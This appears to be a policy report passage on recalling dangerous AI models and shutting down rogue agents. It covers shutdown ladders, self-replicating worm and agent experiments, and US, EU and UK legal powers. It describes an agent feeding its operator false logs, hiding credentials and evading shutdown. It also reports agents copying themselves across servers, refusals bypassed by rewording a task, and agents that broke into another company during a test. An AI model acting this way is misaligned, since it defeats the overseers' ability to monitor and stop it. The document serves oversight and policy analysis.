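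Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can defeat both watermarks and heritage inference with some effort, but argue that the methods make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards. That is a reasonable claim for models that people publish or sell, but it doesn't apply to a copy on a private machine, which nobody submits for testing. Developers also seem to have made little use of these tools. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tracing methods in the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025, or in those for several widely used image and video generators. Some developers may use such methods without writing about them, but the operators of a sharing site can't look for a watermark they don't know about.

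### How long willing companies need

Companies can take months to remove a model even when they want to. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warned that if these models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

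The reference to years and billions of dollars comes from a comparison with telecoms equipment. American carriers bought cheap hardware from Huawei and ZTE despite a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen make a different claim about AI in their foreword, where they write that tracing a model's descendants is far harder than locating a piece of equipment, and that replacing them "can take months of work".

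The evidence from the companies fits the claim about months better than the one about years. The delivery company DoorDash told investigators that it had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude, also because it had built other software around the model. In both cases, the time needed seems to have depended more on how deeply the organisation had built the model into its systems than on whether the weights were open.

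Finding the models could take longer than replacing them. DoorDash and Airbnb had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, so their contracts and payment records would not have revealed the models. Customers of Cursor had no easy way to learn that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model. The chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. In any recall, whatever country the model came from, such a list would let a company quickly find out whether the warning applied to it.

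Removing these models from the whole economy might still take years. Thousands of companies may be running them without knowing it, and the committees examined only three. The chairmen were also promoting an American alternative to Chinese models, and the comparison with Huawei is the strongest argument for it. Their report is better evidence of how hard it is to find these models than of how long it takes to replace them.

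A ban on company use would also miss some of the people who worry the committees most. The committees describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used an openly available hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker would still have had the tool and the model if every American company had deleted its DeepSeek models that summer.

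### What 99 percent coverage leaves

If 10,000 complete copies of a dangerous model existed and a recall persuaded or compelled people to delete 99 percent of them, 100 copies would remain, even though that coverage would be an extraordinary success for any recall. In practice, the total number of copies would be a guess. Even download counts would help little, because a company's servers may download the same file every time they start.

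The remaining holders can make more copies. If each of the 100 makes one for somebody else, there are 200, and after seven such rounds there are 12,800, more than before the recall. One holder who puts the file back on a public site could reverse the recall even faster, as could an agent that spreads copies of itself. A carmaker that recalls 99 percent of its faulty cars doesn't have this problem, because the remaining cars can't multiply.

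The 100 remaining copies are also unlikely to be typical of the original 10,000. Suppose that 50 of the original holders want the model for its dangerous ability. Ten of them lose their copies, perhaps because they relied on a host that dropped the model, and the other 40 ignore the recall. People who want the dangerous ability then hold 40 of the 100 remaining copies, compared with 50 of the original 10,000.

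| Holders | Copies before | Deleted | Remaining | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 9,950 | 9,890 | 60 | 99.4% |
| People who intend harm | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 99% |

The developer could truthfully announce 99 percent coverage even though four-fifths of the people it was worried about still have the model. The share of copies held by these people has risen from one in 200 before the recall to two in five after it. If danger is proportional to the number of such people, the recall has reduced it by about a fifth. Nearly all of the burden has fallen on users who were doing no harm.

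These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two groups follows from how withdrawal works. Warnings, replacements and licences depend on the holder's cooperation. Takedowns affect people who need someone else to supply the file or run it. None of these measures stops someone who has a saved copy, suitable hardware and a harmful purpose.

Skilled holders can also supply the model to less skilled people. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. They point out that ordinary users don't need to know how to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result. One capable group among the forty remaining holders could therefore restore the model to thousands of people who would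 never have kept a copy.

The effect of a partial withdrawal depends on how many people it takes to cause the harm. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. That harm grows with the number of people involved, and many of them probably rely on easy-to-find, ready-made models. Removing those models from popular sites could therefore prevent much of the harm, even if every expert kept a copy. For an attack on a power grid or the design of a pathogen, a single competent group may be enough, so a recall that misses that group would prevent very little.

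## Stopping copies that run outside any provider's control

When a dangerous agent runs on weights that nobody can withdraw, and its operator will not or cannot stop it, defenders have to deny it the things it needs: machines, electricity, a network connection and usually money or stolen passwords. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough.

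The paper considers a moderately dangerous agent, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles if an agent threatened civilisation. In its main scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's closed weights for private deployment and fine-tunes them for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building that houses many companies' computers. Over several weeks it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

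### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The developer or the company using the model | The agent hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and revocation of credentials | The developer or the cloud company | The agent holds passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
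| 3. Shutdown of the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, the exchanges that link them, and the colocation operator | Many private companies have to cooperate, one missed connection is enough for the agent, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
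| 6. Disconnection from the power grid | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

In the scenario, the first step fails because the logs are false. The second fails because the agent has created extra credentials under the firm's verified billing account, and no complete list of them exists. The third fails because the licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware. An expiring key on the weights could have given the developer some control, but only if the licence had required one.

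The data centre's operator is probably best placed to stop the agent, since it could switch off the firm's machines without affecting other tenants. But the firm is a paying customer and could truthfully say that its logs look normal, so a cautious operator might wait for a court order. Cutting the firm's network connections instead would also stop the agent from reaching its victims, if none were missed.

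Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the early steps might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, it is unable to act, someone has turned the developer's own systems against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that the agent is out of control. A capable agent could cause any of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so a planner who treated them as independent would underestimate the chance of all four happening together.

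Better technology would do little to help people agree on when to act. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds in the industry's safety frameworks for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warned that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, so the easier steps may no longer work if officials wait until they are certain.

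### Why cutting the power is a weak last step

Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running when their grid connection fails. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power did this. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing Virginia's environmental regulator, describes a substation fire in the summer of 2025 after which data centres in Loudoun County used backup power for several days. That would give an agent that needs an hour to move elsewhere plenty of time.

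Data centres can run on backup generators when they aren't drawing power from the grid, and the US government has relied on this. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators to free grid power for home air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Stopping an agent by cutting the power would therefore require somebody to shut down the generators too, and anyone with that kind of access to the building could more easily switch off the machines running the agent.

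Electricity law adds further delay. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for software in one building endangering people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually obtain a court order, but the agent could copy itself in the meantime. A utility asked to act without an order would have to worry about the site's other tenants, which might include a hospital or an emergency service. Colgan and colleagues add that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

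Officials also have to know which building to disconnect. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the data centres used for training. Strong systems may also run across several computers at once, which is why Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) concludes that there is no single machine to unplug.

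Colgan and colleagues consider only agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They write that if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, shutting it down is unlikely to work. Two experiments in 2026 tested how well agents can copy themselves.

### How well agents copy themselves

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by patching the flaws those attacks use. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to work out a different attack for each machine. They tested it 15 times, each time letting it run for seven days without human help in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits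 on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip.

On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62 percent of the network. Only 44 percent of its attempts to take control succeeded. The rest failed mostly because the model wrote faulty code, but each new copy could retry machines that earlier copies had failed to enter. Three machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, and the worm took full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts by using published advisories.

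The researchers deliberately made the network easy to attack. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or a program watching for intruders. They also gave the worm ready-made tools for copying itself. In the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of the researchers' own chips, so those runs do not show that a worm could run entirely on stolen hardware. A separate test came closer to showing this. In 22 of 32 attempts (69 percent), the worm set up a working model and a new copy of itself on a compromised machine with a suitable chip.

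*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, 2026) mainly tests whether agents can copy a model to another server. The researchers told agents to break into a server running a deliberately vulnerable website, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The rates in the table exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

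| Agent | Model it copied | Working copies / attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 / 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 / 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 / 48 | 33% |

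The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight Qwen model instead. If a hosted model did this outside a laboratory, its developer could switch it off, but the less capable model it had installed would keep running. Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, so rates measured in early 2026 probably understate what newer models can do. Refusals offer little protection. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times, but inconsistently, and describing the task differently could get around its refusals.

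In another test, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy attacked a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland attacked one in India. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction, until the researchers stopped it.

These servers were also easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no defensive layers, and the agent knew where to find it. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in the real world to be finding servers with suitable chips that the agent can reach and break into.

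Both teams told their agents to spread, so neither experiment shows that an agent would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its evaluations. Models' measured ability to replicate had nonetheless risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years. The lack of spontaneous attempts is some reassurance about rogue AI, but not about criminals, who can tell an agent to spread.

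### When a population of copies keeps growing

A population of copies grows if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before defenders remove it.

new copies per copy = attempts before removal × success rate

At Qwen3.6-27B's 33 percent success rate, a copy needs about three attempts to replace itself. Each replication in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, defenders would have at most about three hours to remove a typical copy if the population is to shrink. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 6 percent of attempts at the third step of a chain. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts, which would give defenders 8 to 17 hours.

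Companies are much slower than this. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. In that time, a copy that made one attempt an hour and succeeded a third of the time could produce 80 more, if it could find 240 suitable targets. It would probably run short of poorly defended servers with the right chips long before then, and the worm's growth in the Toronto network slowed as it ran out of easy machines. Defenders can therefore reduce the number of copies by removing them sooner or by leaving them fewer machines to attack.

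### The argument that a released model may be impossible to stop

Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain dangerous models. Barnett reasons that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but running it takes only a few. To prevent a dangerous model from being trained, a government can watch a limited number of large data centres. Once a model's weights have leaked, the government has to watch every group of chips large enough to run it.

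Barnett thinks a dangerous model would very likely run on a cluster too small for the authorities to monitor. Stopping people from using it could then become "effectively impossible". An agent that could acquire computers, copy itself and adapt to shutdown attempts would be even harder to stop.

Ordinary training leaves many copies and saved versions of a model spread across many chips. Even before a release, nobody has a reliable way to prove to another government that all of them have been deleted. Barnett therefore classes developing such a model, as well as releasing it, as almost impossible to reverse.

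Barnett also expects dangerous models to need less hardware over time. Estimates suggest that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. Training itself could then move to unmonitored clusters.

The claim about running models is well supported, since Palisade's smaller Qwen model needs only one A100. But the argument concerns models that could cause a catastrophe, either directly or after being modified, and Barnett does not put existing models in that class. Stopping nearly all copies of such a model could still be a failure. Against an agent like the ones in the two experiments, defenders can accept a partial result, in which the number of copies keeps falling and each one is expensive to run. Their chances of achieving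 this depend largely on who owns the machines.

### Stolen machines

If an agent spreads by breaking into computers, the owners of those computers have a strong reason to remove it. Once they know about it, they can disconnect an infected machine, erase it and reinstall its software. They can also patch the flaw the agent used and replace any stolen passwords.

These steps need coordination. In the Toronto design, surviving copies can break back into cleaned machines, so cleaning one machine at a time may achieve little. Owners do better to disconnect every suspect machine before repairing any. They can also concentrate on the machines that run the model. Only five of the 33 machines in Toronto's network were meant to have chips that could run it, and copies on the others needed a model running elsewhere to plan new attacks.

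Dividing a network into sections also helps, because a compromised machine can then reach only a few others. Guan and colleagues write on the project's website that their undivided test network is a worst case and that they expect even basic divisions to limit the worm substantially. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that dividing networks, isolating machines, revoking credentials and patching still block the worm's routes. These expectations are reasonable, but the Toronto experiment tested none of these defences.

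The worm was also slower than ordinary worms. It needed about five days to reach half the network because it had to query its model hundreds of times for each target, though faster chips and more efficient models would shorten that time. It also left traces that monitoring software could look for, but the researchers had deliberately given it no way to hide, and a criminal would not show that restraint.

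Patching is the least dependable of these defences because many owners do it late. WannaCry, a worm that disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Guan and colleagues report that their worm can exploit a flaw within hours of its publication, so a company that patches once a month would be exposed for weeks. Owners who don't know a machine is infected won't clean it.

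In the Brown scenario, the victims could remove the agent from their own networks, but it would still be running in the data centre. A hospital that reset all its passwords would lock the agent out until it found another way in. This would reduce the harm, perhaps cut off some payments, and give the authorities more time to deal with the data centre.

### Rented machines and money

An agent can also rent the hardware it needs. Air and colleagues price an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, so running one copy of the smaller Qwen model would cost $24 to $48 a day. An agent extorting hundreds of organisations could easily afford that. But the rental company can stop the machine within minutes once someone convinces the company there is a problem, and it may also know who is paying.

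The company first has to identify the right customer. In the Brown scenario the agent uses the account of a real firm that has passed the usual checks, so stricter identity checks would not have stopped it. An investigator might find the firm more quickly by tracing the consulting fees than by looking only at network traffic.

Banks and payment companies can freeze the agent's money. This could stop it from renting more machines, but machines it has already paid for would keep running, and a data centre may give a customer weeks to settle an overdue bill. Freezing the money is therefore too slow to stop an attack in progress, but it could keep the agent from recovering after its machines have stopped. It would not affect copies on stolen machines, which the agent doesn't pay for.

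Rented copies can also cross borders quickly. The four machines in Palisade's chain belonged to three cloud companies in four countries. To stop every copy, an investigator would have had to persuade all three companies to shut down their machines, and a slow reply from one could have left a working copy able to start again. A shared emergency contact list among cloud companies would cost little and would probably save more time than a new legal power to disconnect data centres from the grid.

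### Machines the operator owns

Barnett's argument is strongest where someone runs the model on their own hardware and wants to keep it running. That person will not remove the model, pays no rent for the hardware and may not need the internet. A single A100 draws at most about 400 watts, less than a toaster, so its electricity use would not reveal it. The authorities have to find the person by ordinary investigation and then seize the machine. That may work against one criminal group but not against thousands of people with copies in many countries.

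Barnett first proposes controls on chips. Manufacturers could build in a mechanism that makes each chip securely prove its location before it will work, and governments could limit how much small buyers purchase directly, so that they use chips in large data centres over the internet instead. Over time this would move more of the dangerous uses onto rented machines, where a provider can stop them. It would also burden the hospitals and companies that run their own models.

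The measures would do much less about hardware already in use. Chips sold without the mechanism would continue to work, and smugglers have moved some to places where no government has a record of them. Smaller models may not need data-centre chips. Air and colleagues say the two smaller Qwen models that replicated themselves can run on high-end consumer graphics cards. Tracking chips is therefore more promising for large models than for the small ones that have already copied themselves in tests.

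### Measures with global reach

If copies had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the US government, officials might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and finds none of them likely to be reliable.

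One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. A single detonation produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, so the data centres might survive while the power grid around them failed. People would then lack the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

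Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate. Governments could try to disrupt the systems that route traffic and look up addresses, or physically disconnect important equipment. But the internet has many routes and spans many countries, so some connections would probably survive. The shutdown would severely harm essential services, and it wouldn't stop copies already running on their own machines.

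Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt down the rogue one. This would be more precise, but nobody knows whether such programs would work against a sophisticated opponent, and they might themselves escape control, leaving the defenders with a second rogue AI.

Any of these measures would be far too destructive to use against the agent in the Brown scenario, which runs in one data centre. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as dividing networks and cutting power to data centres, but expects them to be an important part of any overall strategy. The paper recommends planning and coordination before a crisis. For an agent in a known data centre, that could mean including the operator in an advance agreement on evidence and emergency contacts, like the one a private deployment needs.

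## Who may order a recall, and which copies the order reaches

Agreements made in advance work with companies that want to cooperate, but an official needs legal power to compel a developer or data centre that refuses to stop a dangerous model. As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom clearly lets anyone order every copy of a model switched off. The US government has used export controls as a substitute, and the EU has a recall power that binds only the company supplying the model. Most other shutdown powers are still bills or recommendations.

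Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches even though it is unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. How quickly an order takes effect also matters.

### Export controls as a recall power

The US Commerce Department can privately tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows such letters for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, and Commerce has used them fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The company must comply as soon as it receives the letter, with no public rule or hearing beforehand.

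The letter that Anthropic received on June 12, 2026 cited two provisions. One covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review calls this provision an odd choice. The letter applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made possible. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems a more natural basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

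Commerce did not have to prove its case in court before issuing the order, which took effect at once. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary court review, so a company that objects is largely limited to arguing that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's wider complaint that the government has enormous power over leading models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. The government also lacks milder options. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that without a trusted process for evaluating models, officials fall back on emergency controls and closed-door pressure.

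Export law is also poorly suited to a recall because it restricts foreigners' access to a model but lets Americans keep using it. If an American bank runs its own copy of a restricted model and only American staff use it, the bank exports nothing and could lawfully keep the copy running, however dangerous the model is. But if the bank employs foreign nationals, the bank itself has to prevent them from accessing the model. Greenberg Traurig warns that customers may need such controls even for people who never log in to the model directly, because a company's internal tools and agents can pass requests along automatically.

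The export regulations probably don't cover published weights at all, because they exclude software that its maker has made freely available to the public. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exclusion for software as widely disseminated as Fable 5. That argument looks strained for a model whose weights never left controlled machines, but it is much easier to make for an open-weight model. The only power the US government has used to recall a commercial model is therefore weakest against open-weight models, which are the hardest to recall.

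Commerce later eased the order with a letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, that lifted the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, for their foreign employees and for those of Anthropic. The order had in effect become a way for the government to choose Anthropic's customers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result a licensing regime, though "not the one anyone asked for". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop leading AI from spreading and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home.

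### The European Commission's power under Article 93

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The power has applied since August 2, 2026. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

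The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and a scientific panel can alert it to a risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU as a whole. A recall is more drastic, but the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate", a vaguer condition. A European court reviewing a recall would still probably expect evidence at least as strong as for risk-reduction measures.

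The procedure is better suited to negotiating with a company than to handling an emergency. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Providers normally have at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. The Commission can shorten or skip that period in urgent cases, but it has no standing arrangement for ordering a shutdown within the hour.

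Article 93 binds only the provider. That is enough for a hosted model, because the provider can block European users or everyone. A provider that has published its weights can do little more than delete the download page and warn people. National authorities can separately order corrective action on AI systems built on a model, including from a business that only uses the system, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. Such an order could reach a private deployment in a hospital, but not someone who runs downloaded weights at home for a personal, non-professional purpose, because the Act does not regulate that person as a user.

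### State law and the full shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's current law on leading models, *SB 53*, does not let officials order a recall, and neither does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. The RAISE Act also relies on published safety plans, incident reports and fines.

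Reports can also arrive too late to help with a recall. California generally allows 15 days for a report, and New York will allow 72 hours. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face on July 20, 2026. If the deadline had run from that date, a report could have reached California as late as August 4, ten days after OpenAI had ended all training and inference on the model. New York's deadline would have been July 23. California's law may not have required a report at all. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that when Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review in September, he asked how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the summer's break-ins.

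California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, but it covered the model and derivatives only where they were "controlled by a developer". An earlier version without that limit had alarmed people who publish open models, because they could not have complied. The limit made compliance possible by excluding every copy the developer could not stop. A developer could therefore have met the duty while thousands of downloaded copies kept running, and publishing the weights would have reduced what it had to be able to shut down.

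SB 1047 would have partly filled this gap by requiring companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or operate models, regardless of who developed the models. The duty would have applied only to customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and running one takes far less.

### The proposals of 2026

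The most detailed shutdown bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order a company to suspend particular accounts, cut off users' access, stop inference or shut the model down, in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights, tell users as far as it could and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then verify. Disobeying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

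The bill allows an order only after a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred, so a danger that officials foresee is not enough. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. They also include loss of control, which the bill defines as the model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. All these incidents must happen outside structured testing.

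The bill may not cover either of the two main cases of 2026. Its sponsors introduced it in light of OpenAI's admission about its agents, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). But those agents were taking part in a test. OpenAI could argue that the exception for testing covered everything they did, and the government could reply that the test ended when they broke into another company. Most of the attack also came from a research prototype, and a prototype without customers would not meet the bill's requirement that a company offer the model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The bill would probably not have covered the jailbreak of Fable 5 in June either, because it involved people getting around a filter and nobody had shown any harm.

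The bill would give developers 15 days to report covered incidents, so officials could also have to wait for the information they need. The Secretary could by rule widen the definitions of covered companies and models, taking into account how developers make weights available. Entities that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would stay exempt.

Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power in a draft bill that it had been circulating in Congress, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the draft would not require an incident first, but its test is hard to meet. The administration would probably have failed it in June, since its public evidence concerned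 a few software flaws that older models could also find. It might well have failed against OpenAI's agents too, because their attack was serious but hardly catastrophic. The developer would also hold most of the technical evidence.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes two more federal proposals that appeared in the autumn. The SAFE AI Act, an outline from three House members, includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The updated FRONTIER Act concentrates on finding problems early. It would create an Office of AI Security, penalise near misses and give independent evaluators access inside companies.

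California may act sooner. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations, published on November 18, that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require developers to prepare verified shutdown procedures. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. It would not have applied to OpenAI, which stopped its own model once it understood the problem. The recommendations would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

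The UK has no statute written for recalling AI models. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage. These could perhaps extend to shutting down computers, but nobody has tested that use. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. Any British switch would have limited reach, because ministers could order machines in Britain to stop, but much of what British hospitals and companies use runs on American companies' systems. American orders can also affect Britain, as NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* notes of the June order.

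### Which copies each order would reach

The table applies these texts to the four release modes. Some entries are interpretations that no court has tested.

| Power | Hosted model | Managed cloud service | Private deployment | Weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls (in force) | Yes, for foreign users | Yes, for foreign users | Only where foreign nationals use it | Probably not, if the developer published them |
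| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | Yes, in the EU | Yes, through the provider | Only if the provider can make the customer stop | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | If the developer controlled the copy | If the developer controlled the copy | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Yes, for large companies | Yes, and the order could go directly to a large cloud company | Unclear | Only where a large company serves the model to others |

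The Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to stop inference on its technology. Unlike SB 1047, it does not limit this duty to copies the company controls. Read broadly, it would force suppliers to build a remote switch into every private deployment. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, such a switch could make a military supplier a procurement risk. A supplier might then be unable to satisfy both the Act and procurement law.

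For downloaded weights, the government would have to direct its orders at whoever distributes or runs the files. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) favours a ban on any open or closed model that fails a safety assessment. MacCarthy argues that most people depend on a site such as Hugging Face for the weights or on a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft for the hardware, and that American law can reach all of these. A ban would push dangerous models underground, and ordinary companies would not use them there.

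Critics reply that such a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans while attackers abroad kept downloading. MacCarthy answers that governments still outlaw guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws. The comparison supports a modest case for a ban, because prohibition can reduce a harm without ending it, but it is weakest where one remaining copy is enough to cause a catastrophe. MacCarthy also accepts that American law cannot easily reach offshore facilities, and wants the United States to require safety tests for access to its market and to seek cooperation with China. For now, the administration's voluntary review programme apparently excludes open-weight models.

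An order to remove files might also conflict with the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. A site ordered to delete weights would probably argue that they are protected too, though they are harder to see as expression, since nobody writes or reads them.

### Why have a standing power at all

The main argument for letting governments order a recall is that developers have strong reasons to delay. A developer loses revenue and customers when it stops a model, while much of the harm from leaving the model running falls on other people. Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5. It may have been right about that jailbreak, but a company that was wrong could have done the same. Governments can also have evidence that developers lack, such as intelligence about who is attacking whom.

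A statute could restrain officials as well as empower them. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process", and the events of June show how a government may act without a clear process. But a new statute restrains officials only if they cannot bypass it. The Kill Switch Act does not change export controls, so an official who could not show a covered incident could still ask Commerce to send a letter.

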